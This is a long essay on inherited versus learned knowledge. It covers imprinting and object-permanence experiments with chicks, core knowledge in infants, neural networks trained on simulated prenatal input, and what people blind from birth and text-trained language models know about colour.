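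Human infants make poor subjects for this kind of test. Versace and Vallortigara (2015) explain in *Origins of Knowledge* that newborn babies can do little that an experimenter could measure, and that experimenters may not raise a child in darkness or isolation. By the time infants can reach for things, they have been watching the world for months. An expectation that appears at four months may come from those months of looking, or it may mature on an inherited schedule, as teeth do.

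Hatching in darkness doesn't exclude all experience. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species partly because they heard their own calls while still in the egg. A chick's retina also becomes active before any light reaches it.

### Objects that go out of sight

Most of the experiments rely on filial imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching. The object is normally its mother, but it can be a piece of red cardboard. The chick stays near the object and tries to rejoin it after a separation, so researchers can offer the chick two places to go and measure how long it spends at each.

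Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, raised about 150 chicks singly, each with a red triangle hanging in a plain grey cage. On the third day, they put each chick between two figures for six minutes. One group of 44 chose between a triangle with a black bar across its middle and a triangle whose middle was missing, with the bar placed elsewhere. Both figures had the same amount of red and black. The chicks spent more time near the triangle with the bar across it, as if they saw the triangle continue behind the bar.

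To test whether the chicks simply preferred compact figures, Regolin and Vallortigara gave another 29 chicks a choice between the triangle behind the bar and a broken triangle with half of the bar on each side of the gap. This broken figure was compact, but the background was visible through its middle. These chicks also preferred the triangle behind the bar. In a second experiment, 29 chicks raised with a partly covered triangle preferred a whole triangle to fragments, while 30 raised with the fragments preferred fragments. The chicks in the first experiment had never seen anything cover their triangle, not even their own bodies.

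Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, asked what chicks expect of a completely hidden object. They trained chicks to rejoin a small object behind one of two identical screens. They then hid the object and offered two screens that differed in height, width or slant, and the chicks chose the only one that could have concealed it. Chicks that had never pecked or touched the object made the same choice, so they had not learned from touch that it was solid. But they had seen it disappear behind screens during training.

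In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks with no experience of objects being hidden. For four days, each chick lived in a virtual room containing one moving object and nothing that could hide it. Two virtual screens then rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid over the object and carried it away, and seven of the eight still went to the right place. Eight is a small sample, but the team recorded more than 700 trials for each chick.

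A second experiment gave chicks evidence against the expectation. Four chicks lived in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, and four lived in a normal world. After thousands of these events, both groups still searched where the object had disappeared. A learner that began 99 per cent confident that hidden objects move continuously would fall below 50 per cent after seven violations, even if each violation were only twice as probable in a world without continuous motion. Either the chicks' expectation was almost immune to evidence, or whatever guided their search wasn't learning from these events.

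Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, favours the latter explanation in a blog post, *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*. He suggests, as a hunch, that an ancient part of the brain maps the surroundings and estimates, for each direction, whether something there is worth approaching. If this circuit shifts its estimates along with visible motion, the chick will go where the object was heading, without needing any general belief about objects. Earlier work by Wood's group is some evidence against a completely fixed circuit, because chicks that grew up with objects moving in visible jumps became worse at finding hidden ones.

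The skill also depends on what the chick is looking for. In *Detour behaviour in the domestic chick*, Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) reported that chicks looked behind the correct screen for a ball they had imprinted on, but searched at random for a hidden mealworm. With a cagemate present, they could follow the mealworm's movement too. Being alone may therefore have disrupted their search for food, so their failures may not show that they forgot the worm.

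### Faces and animate motion

Chicks also hatch with preferences that would help them find a hen. They approach patterns with two spots above a third, arranged like eyes and a mouth, even if they have never seen a face. Human babies a few hours old follow such a pattern with their eyes more than a scrambled version. Chicks and human newborns also prefer a walking animal, shown only as points of light on its joints, to the same animal rotating rigidly.

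Crude cues are enough to trigger these preferences. In 2005, Vallortigara, Regolin and Fabio Marconato found that chicks hatched in the dark approached lights that moved like a walking cat as readily as lights that moved like a walking hen. *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* (Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara, 2010) reports that chicks preferred an object that started moving by itself to one that moved only on contact. At the time, researchers had found a similar sensitivity only in human infants of about five months or older, who could have learned it. But Versace and Vallortigara cite a later study in which human newborns also preferred to look at self-propelled objects.

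*Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects* (Versace, Schill and colleagues, 2016) tested another sign of animacy and got the opposite result. Eight-month-old infants expect an animate thing to have something inside it, but inexperienced chicks preferred a hollow cylinder to a closed one. A few separate detectors for useful cues would explain the chick results at least as well as a single inborn concept of an animal.

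### Core knowledge in infants

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist and one of Wood's co-authors, has proposed that human infants inherit a small number of systems of core knowledge, covering such things as objects, number, space and other agents. Each system works on a few principles. The system for objects treats them as connected bodies that move on continuous paths and affect each other only by contact. On this account, children start out knowing that there are objects and learn the details, rather than having to work out from patches of colour that objects exist.

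Her early evidence came from habituation. An experimenter shows an infant one display until the infant loses interest, then shows new ones and measures which the infant looks at longer. Longer looking suggests that the display seems new. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy*, habituated four-month-olds to a rod whose middle was behind a block. If both ends had moved together, the infants later looked longer at two short pieces than at one complete rod, as if they had taken the partly hidden rod for a single object. A follow-up, *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth*, reported the same for rods that moved vertically or towards and away from the infant. When the ends stayed still, infants did not see a single rod, although chicks see partly hidden, stationary triangles as whole.

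Newborn babies given this test in a 1990 study showed no sign of seeing the rod as a whole. Those who think infants learn about objects from experience take this as support. In 2003, Scott Johnson and colleagues found that four-month-olds seldom looked ahead to where a ball would emerge from behind a screen. After watching the ball move with no screen for about two minutes, they looked ahead about as often as six-month-olds. Experience can also remove an expectation. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* describes infants of four and a half months who stopped treating a seemingly unsupported object as strange once they had seen the hidden hand holding it up.

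Defenders of core knowledge reply that newborns see motion poorly, so they may fail to perceive a whole rod because they can't see its ends moving together. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues showed newborns a rod that jumped between positions, which is easier for them to see, and found signs that they did perceive a whole rod. Chicks support the core-knowledge account by showing that a vertebrate brain can have such expectations without the relevant visual experience. But humans are born much less developed than chicks and have more time to learn.

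The evidence for inborn social judgement is weaker. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden figure trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 26 of 28 infants aged six or ten months reached for the helper. Many people took this as a sign that moral evaluation begins before teaching could explain it. In ManyBabies 4, a replication by 37 laboratories on five continents, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues analysed the choices of 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. The helper was chosen by 49 per cent, about what chance would produce. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. The replication is not direct evidence against Spelke's claims about objects,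 but it is a reason to be cautious with any result from a few dozen infants.

### Training machines on a chick's experience

If a general learning system developed the same abilities as a chick from the same experience, we would have less reason to suppose that the chick inherits them. Wood's group has tested this by training artificial neural networks, programs that adjust numerical connections in response to data. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compared chicks and simulated agents raised in the same virtual chambers. Networks can learn from images of such chambers to recognise an object from new angles. But only some of the agents imprinted, whereas most of the chicks came to recognise their object from new views.

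A chick's experience may begin before it hatches. Waves of spontaneous activity travel across its retina, and each wave, like an object, is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings measured in chicks and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on up to 160,000 images of them. Training made the network's responses more alike for images within 300 milliseconds of each other and less alike for images further apart.

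Before training, the networks had none of the three features that Pandey and colleagues looked for in a newborn visual system. After training on waves, their early layers responded in an orderly way to the angle of lines. Their later layers grouped unfamiliar objects by shape, whereas untrained networks had grouped them by colour, and each successive layer drew on a wider area of the image. More training made all three features stronger. Pandey and colleagues conclude that general learning can largely explain how the visual system is organised, so genes need not specify its layout.

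This is good evidence that visual structure can be *learned* before birth. It is weaker evidence for empiricism, although Pandey and colleagues group their view with empiricist theories. The retina produces the waves in the dark, so they are not sensory input in the sense of signals from outside, and anything they contain about hens or screens comes from evolution. An embryo that learns from them is learning from material its own genes helped to make. The training rule also assumes that what comes close together in time belongs together. Sensitivity to lines and shapes is useful for finding hidden objects, but the networks in this study did not have to find any.

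Other experiments show that a suitable starting point can reduce the data and training a network needs. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) compares a network given concepts that infants acquire early with a naive network, both trained on short sequences with animate and inanimate actors. With 320 examples, the prepared network reached perfect accuracy after 100 passes through the data. The naive network reached about 80 per cent after 1,000 passes, and only 87 per cent with four times as many examples.

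### Whether inherited expectations are knowledge

Locke objected that talk of innate knowledge is either false or trivial. It is false if it means that everyone is conscious of certain principles from birth, because young children have never thought of the principles that philosophers propose. It is trivial if it means that everyone has the capacity to come to know them, because people have the capacity to learn whatever they learn, so all knowledge would be innate. Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins favour one figure over another, though a sculptor still has to work to bring out the figure.

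The chicks fit Leibniz's picture better than Locke's alternatives. Presumably they never think about the continuity of motion, but they have more than a general capacity to learn. Four days in the unnatural world did not teach them to search behind the other screen, even though its rule was as regular as the natural world's. Locke could still call this a fact about how their minds work and deny that it is knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with digestion: we inherit the organs that extract nutrients from food, but not the nutrients.

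Carruthers defends innate knowledge against Locke on reliabilist grounds, arguing that natural selection tends to produce true beliefs. He counts a belief as innate if it is bound to appear at some stage of normal development, even if it is absent at birth. He argues that children's understanding of other minds is an example, because by their fifth year they know more about how beliefs, desires and pain affect behaviour than their experience could have taught them.

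Natural selection can act much like learning from evidence. Suppose a population contains several inherited dispositions. If *pᵢ* is the share of animals with disposition *i*, and *wᵢ* is the average number of offspring they leave, then in the simplest model the share in the next generation is

pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ.

Natural selection changes how common an inherited trait is by a formula with the same form as Bayes's rule, with the trait's old share of the population in place of the prior and reproductive success in place of the likelihood. If one chick in a hundred inherits a tendency to look for its mother where she disappeared, and such chicks leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest, they will make up half the population after about 48 generations, without any of them needing to learn anything about hidden objects.

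In the laboratory, researchers have seen selection change what animals learn. Versace and Vallortigara describe an experiment by Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens, who bred fruit flies for dozens of generations in conditions where either a colour or a smell signalled a bad taste. The results supported the idea that how readily animals learn from a signal depends on how reliable it was in their species' past. The biologist Konrad Lorenz had argued in 1941 that what is a priori for an individual can be a posteriori for its species. An empiricist could accept this and still say that the information came from the experience of the animal's ancestors.

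But natural selection favours true beliefs only insofar as they help animals reproduce. Patterns resembling eyes, for example, can make a chicken freeze. If a real predator is deadly and a false alarm does little harm, this response may spread even though it is usually mistaken. Carruthers's argument therefore works better for some inherited expectations than for others. A chick that looks for its mother in the wrong place is likely to lose her, so selection would tend to favour accurate expectations about where hidden things are. Even those expectations, though reliable in the world where the chick's ancestors lived, were wrong every time in Wood's unnatural one.

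The chick experiments also help answer the objection that reliabilism cannot distinguish innate knowledge from ordinary perception, since an experience triggers the belief in both cases. A person who looks at a red table and believes that it is red would have formed a different belief if the table had been green. But the chicks in the natural and unnatural worlds had the same expectation despite opposite experiences, so the information in that expectation must have come from somewhere other than the events they watched.

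### From a crude cue to a particular companion

Imprinting shows how inherited machinery that receives only sensory signals can give an animal a lasting interest in one object. It begins with the rough preferences described above, for things that move by themselves, for face-like patterns, and for certain colours and sizes. John Morton and Mark Johnson use the name CONSPEC for the system that detects faces of the animal's own kind. CONSPEC contains no information about any individual hen, because no genome could describe one in advance.

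These preferences lead the chick to approach something and keep it in view. Jaynes (1956), in *Imprinting*, found that 18 chicks suddenly began to follow a moving object within minutes of seeing it, and that their following improved over the next four days. Meanwhile a learning system, which Morton and Johnson call CONLERN, records what this particular object looks like. The chick then approaches it in preference to other objects, even those that would have attracted it equally well on the first day.

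The preferences and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. Gabriel Horn and colleagues found that chicks with damage to a small region of the forebrain no longer preferred the object they had been trained on, but were still attracted to a hen-like figure. The learning also depends on what the chicks see. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with solid-looking virtual objects learned to recognise them, but chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not.

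In nature, the first large moving thing near a newly hatched chick is nearly always its mother, so a crude cue is enough to direct the chick's learning to her. In a laboratory, the same process attaches the chick to a red triangle. The chick inherits a way of picking something out, and its surroundings determine what it picks out.

It may still be unclear whether the chick wants the triangle or the sight of it. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995), in *Object and spatial representations in detour problems by chicks*, put two-day-old chicks in a corridor where they could see their imprinted object through a small window in a barrier. To reach the object, they had to turn away and lose sight of it. A chick that wanted only to keep the object in view would have stayed at the window. The test does not rule out every goal about sensations, since a chick might have left to get a closer view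 later, but even that chick would have to keep track of an object it could no longer see.

### Can a genome point to a learned concept?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome cannot directly specify most of what people care about. It can wire taste receptors for sugar to a circuit that makes eating more likely, because those receptors develop in a predictable place. But a person's concepts of their family, or of being deceived, form as the brain learns, and the cells that carry them depend on the details of that person's development. The genome is fixed at conception, so it cannot contain an instruction to reward activity in those particular cells.

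Turner held that people reliably come to care about real things such as food, dogs and their families, and not only about sensations, though on his account the inherited rewards respond only to shallow sensory signs of those things. He inferred that learning must connect the signs to the things. In a discussion of an essay he published as TurnTrout, a commenter takes a similar view of the circuit that makes sweet tastes rewarding. Asked whether the circuit wants us to eat sweet food or to taste sweetness, the commenter answers that it wants neither, because it only turns inputs into outputs.

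One objection is that every brain might arrange learned concepts in roughly the same way relative to one another. The genome could then specify the concept of a person by its distances from simpler features, as one can locate a town by its distances from three known cities. Turner replied that people blind from birth use large areas of the brain differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they also care about people. A critic answered that brains could use different areas and still relate concepts to one another in the same way. Nobody knows enough about how brains store concepts to settle this.

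Another critic attacked the phrase "directly specify". A brain results from both a genome and an environment, and one can ask how much a given feature of the brain changes when either one changes. If almost every human environment produces people who care about their families, then in this sense the genome specifies that they will. Turner meant something narrower. Nearly everyone develops cells that detect edges, but he did not count these as directly specified, because they develop through learning. Pandey and colleagues' networks became sensitive to edges by training on retinal waves, which shows how something could be both learned and almost inevitable.

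The chicks support Turner's view of attachments to individuals, since they inherit the cue and the learning rule but have to learn which companion to follow. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that evolution supplies only shallow sensory signs. If Byrnes is right, an inherited circuit can track an unseen object's location without having to find any learned concept. When the chick learns which object to follow, that circuit would already be able to guide its search behind a screen.

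## Colour learned from words, by people blind from birth and by language models

A chick hatched in darkness inherits its expectations about hidden objects. People blind from birth learn most of what they know about colour from sighted people's descriptions, and language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, learn about it from writing. Blind people and language models both help to show how much anyone can know about a sensory quality without the sense that detects it.

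Locke thought that people blind from birth could learn very little about colour from words. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he described a blind man who said he finally understood that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Spence and Di Stefano (2026) point out in *Aligning sensations* that many sighted people have since made the same comparison, including the painter Wassily Kandinsky, perhaps because the colour and the sound are both arousing. So the blind man may have been right about how scarlet relates to other experiences without knowing what it looks like. Philosophers call this structural knowledge, which is knowledge of how things are related to one another but not of what they are like in themselves.

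### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish philosopher, put a problem to Locke about shape, which people can both see and feel. Suppose a man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, and then gains his sight. Could he tell which is which by sight alone? Molyneux and Locke thought not, because he would still have to learn from experience how the shapes he knew by touch look. Leibniz thought he could, as long as someone told him the two objects were the cube and the sphere. The man could then reason that the one with corners must be the cube.

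A fair test needs people who were born with a curable form of blindness and are old enough to follow instructions. Such people are rare in rich countries, where children with curable blindness usually have surgery as infants. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported tests on five patients aged 8 to 17, found through Project Prakash, a programme that treats blind children in India. Before treatment, the patients could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes.

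The team tested each patient within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, using large, simple shapes from a children's toy set. The patient saw or felt one object and then had to pick it out from a pair. Patients chose correctly 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92 per cent when they saw both. When they felt the sample and then looked at the pair, they scored 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers retested three patients on new objects, with no training in between, one after five days, one after a week and one after more than four months. According to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*, about 80 per cent of the time these patients could now recognise by sight an object they had touched.

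The first scores seem to favour Locke, especially since the patients knew that one of the two objects was the one they had felt, which is much like the hint Leibniz wanted to give. But Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, argues that the patients may not have seen the shapes well enough for the test to count. They scored 92 per cent when matching objects by sight alone, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* explains that they could have done this by comparing some simple feature, such as the number of lines, without perceiving shape. Held and colleagues thought it unlikely that the patients had learned to see solid shapes in a few days, since other work suggests that this takes months. Their experiment shows that newly sighted people cannot immediately match seen shapes to felt ones, but it is less clear whether this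 is because they lack a link between sight and touch or just because they see badly.

Colour is a harder case than shape, because no other sense detects it.

### Animals sorted by people who have never seen them

Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University studies what people blind from birth know about appearance. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile. They then checked whether blind and sighted people tended to put the same pairs together.

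Blind people might know about appearance by remembering what others have told them, for example that elephants are grey. If so, they should agree with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues measured ease of description by asking sighted participants to label their piles. They scored description as easier when participants used few words and chose the same ones.

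| Feature | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The results were the opposite. Sighted people gave their colour piles short, consistent labels, such as white for polar bears, sheep and swans, or pink for pigs and flamingos, but blind people did not sort the animals into such groups. The two groups agreed most about shape, even though sighted people struggled to describe their shape piles.

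Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that robins have them without hearing one described. The blind participants' errors support this conclusion. About 30 per cent of them thought that elephants have fur, and 50 per cent thought that hippos do, which is a reasonable guess about a mammal. Almost all sighted participants said that both have bare skin. Most sighted people chose the parrot when asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes gave blind participants the better answer. Over half of them said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while three quarters of the sighted participants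 said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

This method works poorly for colour because colour varies so much within a kind. Knowing that something is a bird is little help in working out whether it is pink or black.

The low agreement on colour has other possible explanations. Locke thought that a blind person, who knows shapes by touch, could learn a statue's shape from a description but not its colour. Hearing that a polar bear is white might likewise mean little to someone who has never seen white. Kim and colleagues say they cannot fully rule this out, although blind people do learn about other purely visual things, such as the difference between a flash and a glow. Another possibility is that people rarely mention the colours of animals. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but later in 2019 Markus Ostarek and colleagues argued, from an analysis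 of text that included film subtitles, that blind people can learn little about typical animal colours from sighted people's language. Either explanation could account for the colour scores without any inference from kinds, but neither explains why people would say that hippos have fur.

### Why a stop sign is red

If blind people reason about appearance, they might know why things have the colours they do even when they don't know the colours. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) investigated this with 20 blind and 19 sighted participants. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study's three experiments.

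Participants first named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted. Participants also judged whether two objects of the same type would probably share a colour. Both groups agreed that two strawberries or two stop signs probably would, but that two books might well not. So people could know whether two bananas would probably be the same colour without knowing what colour bananas are.

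In another experiment, participants imagined finding an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with objects such as a green gem used for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals in the home. They then estimated how likely the next object of the same kind was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again expected colour to be consistent in natural objects, and in manufactured ones whose colour had a purpose. Since the objects were fictional, participants must have been applying a general understanding of colour rather than recalling facts about them.

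Finally, participants explained why things have their colours. About a third of each group said that natural objects just are that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the thing easier to see. Conversation conveys this kind of understanding better than it conveys isolated facts about colour. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that this is the opposite of what people since Locke have assumed, which is that blind people could pick up the facts but would miss any deeper understanding.

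Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs with similar shapes but different purposes, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Both groups gave more colours to the object whose purpose many colours would serve. A blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average for a large sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. The two groups gave different reasons for their estimates. For example, a sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and colours catch a child's attention.

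Blind people may make little use of what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* cites an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort the foods into groups.

### Comparing two patterns of similarity

Blind people know more about colour than just what colour particular things are. According to *Consensus Paper*, a 2020s review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Researchers have looked for the same structure in language models.

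A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which changes as the word passes through the model's successive layers. One cannot compare a list of numbers with an experience of red, but one can compare the relations among the vectors with the relations among the colours. The method, representational similarity analysis, works as follows:

1. Choose a set of colour words and record the model's vector for each.
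2. Calculate how similar the vectors are for every pair of words.
3. For the same pairs, find out how similar the colours look to people.
4. Check whether the pairs that are most similar in the model are also the most similar for people.

Suppose the similarities for three colours are these:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Orange and green | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Red and green | 0.1 | 0.7 |

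The model's numbers are higher overall, but only their order matters. Both columns rank red and orange above each of the other pairs. They disagree about which of the remaining two pairs is more similar. That makes two agreements and one disagreement, so a common measure, Kendall's τ, gives

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

Identical orders would give 1, and unrelated orders would give about 0.

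### The first results from text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this method to BERT and two other models of the time, all trained on text alone. They took the 18 colour terms that Americans use most often, which make 153 pairs. For the human side they used CIELAB, a map of colours in three dimensions (light to dark, red to green, blue to yellow) on which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. Fifty-one people had named 330 colour samples, so the team could place each word at the average position of the samples that people gave that name. They converted a distance *d* between two words into a similarity with the formula

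similarity = exp(−0.001 d²).

Colours 10 units apart get a similarity of 0.90, and colours 50 units apart get 0.08. Distance beyond 50 units makes almost no difference, just as people find both blue and green simply unlike red.

To get the vectors, they put each colour word into several hundred simple sentences about objects that come in many colours, such as skirts and fans. In the best layer of BERT, τ was 0.24, which means that the model and CIELAB put about 62 per cent of comparisons in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. A simpler system that learns one fixed vector for each word reached 0.23. The BERT result is modest, but it is hard to explain unless text carries some information about how colours look.

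Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict a sample's position in CIELAB from the vectors for its names. BERT's vectors explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than a control with shuffled colours. This result is weaker evidence than the similarity comparison, though it looks far more impressive than a τ of 0.24. Counts of which words appear next to each colour word scored almost as high, at 72. The test samples also had mostly the same names as the training samples, so any set of distinct vectors would probably have done fairly well.

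In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could learn from a few examples to connect such a structure to something outside it. They described a small grid in text, gave the model examples of what "left" meant there, and then tested it on "right". They did the same with colours, using numerical codes for shades. The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, could apply several words that its examples had not covered. A plausible explanation for directions is that the model already had the relations among the words, so examples of a few were enough to fix what the rest referred to. For colours, the model may also have memorised some of the answers from web pages, which often print colour codes beside colour names.

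### What newer models do

By 2024, language models agreed with people much more closely. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models directly how similar two stimuli were, in six domains including colour, pitch and taste. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six, and their answers about colour reproduced the colour wheel. Newer models also state facts about colour that many people don't know. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. They add that smaller models may call bananas green, because writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual.

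In the study of fairy tale books and manuals, GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. The differences it gave between the two objects in a pair correlated with blind people's answers (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people's (0.23). Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far higher than the human estimates. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model has anything like a causal understanding of why objects are colourful, or imitates one from its much larger stock of examples. They describe the version they used as trained only on text. But OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a model that accepts images, and has not published its training data, so GPT-4 is a less certain case of learning from words alone than BERT.

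Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found a limit to what such models learn. They compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words on many scales. The models matched people best on scales that had little to do with the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. They did less well on scales for how far people experience a thing by sight, touch or smell, and worst on scales for how far people act on it with the hands, feet or other parts of the body. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual scales.

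This is consistent with the results on colour similarity. Colours vary along only three dimensions, and people have written about them at length, but they have written much less about how much they use their feet or mouths when dealing with a flower. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's models of the same period, all several generations old by 2026. Many of the leading models since then have trained on images, so they are poor tests of what text alone can teach.

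Recent studies have therefore used smaller models with public weights, which also let researchers examine the models' internal representations. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) tested versions of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen, and mapped the colours at each layer. The map was fragmented in the early layers, formed a circle much like the human colour wheel in the middle layers, and broke up again towards the end. The maps for pitch and taste changed in a similar way, while the map for emotions lasted longer.

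Singh and Chopra used web colour codes, not colour words, and such a code already specifies a position in a colour space. The three pairs of characters in #9B081A give the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. These are 155, 8 and 26, or 61, 3 and 10 per cent. The models could partly decode this, and one continuation of the prompt described the colour as 60 per cent red, 3 per cent green and 10 per cent blue. Some of the circle may therefore come from reading the code as numbers rather than from what people have written about how colours look. Singh and Chopra warn that a similar geometry is not evidence of human-like perception.

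That objection is weaker against *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which examines written descriptions of colours and also finds that the match with CIELAB rises and then fades. At its peak, the match was three to four times as strong for descriptions containing a basic colour term, such as "bright red", as for those without one, such as "dull teal". The paper attributes the fading to training, which rewards a model for predicting words. The layout of colours may help with this in earlier layers, but prediction doesn't require the last layers to preserve it.

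Models that learn from pictures still seem to have an advantage in matching the details of people's judgements of colour similarity. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, most closely reproduced the fine structure of those judgements.

### Whose senses supplied the information

When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 why it had given its answer for instruction manuals, it began "Most I've seen usually have a base color", repeating the way sighted people talk. Everything a text-trained model gets right about colour depends on writers who could see, or who had learned from others who could, and so does much of what blind people know about it. Testimony can therefore give a mind extensive knowledge of colour without its own colour vision, but these cases do not show that anyone could have worked out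 the colour circle if nobody had ever seen colour.

Blind people are also far from pure thinkers in Chalmers's sense, because they have four other senses and a body. They can feel that a fire is hot before they learn that people call red a warm colour. Their high agreement with sighted people about the shapes of animals may come partly from handling pets, toys and models. It is therefore risky to treat what they know as evidence of what language does by itself, which is one reason researchers have been interested in text-trained language models.

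Brain imaging offers some evidence that blind people don't use another sense as a stand-in for colour, as Locke's blind man did with the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which people judged the similarity of colour words during a brain scan. In sighted people, a part of the visual cortex involved in colour vision responded to how similar the colours were, while in blind people the response came from regions related to language. The two groups could therefore reach similar answers in different ways, with blind people relying on something more like verbal knowledge than imagined sounds.

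Colour may be unusual in this respect. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, studied words for animals and for kinds of light, such as "sparkle", and found no especially large difference between blind and sighted people anywhere in the cortex. They also found no sign that these words drew on early visual areas in sighted people. If a sighted person's grasp of "sparkle" is largely abstract, a blind person who learns the word from conversation may be missing less than we might expect.

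### Mary and the colour red

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described a brilliant scientist, Mary, who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and learned about the world from books and a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about light, eyes and brains, including everything that happens in a person who sees a ripe tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued:

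1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So there are facts about colour vision that are not physical facts.

Mary has less to overcome than a blind person. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out that she can see black, white and grey, which many scientists count as colours. In a well-lit room she sees them with her cones, the eye cells that also let people see red. She has the equipment for colour vision but has never been anywhere she could use all of it.

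Mary would also pass every test in the studies above that uses only words. She could sort the 30 animals by colour without a mistake, explain why stop signs are red, and say how similar any two colours look to people. If she still learns something when she leaves the room, a perfect score would not show that someone knows what red looks like. A low score doesn't show that someone failed for lack of that knowledge, because blind participants who did not know that swans and polar bears are both white lacked a fact that Mary had read in her room.

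David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argue that Mary gains the ability to recognise, imagine and remember red, rather than knowledge of a new fact. Similarly, someone could memorise a complete manual on cycling and still fall off at the first attempt. When they finally learn to ride, they have not discovered a fact that the manual left out. If Mary's new knowledge is of this kind, she does learn something, but Jackson's conclusion about non-physical facts does not follow.

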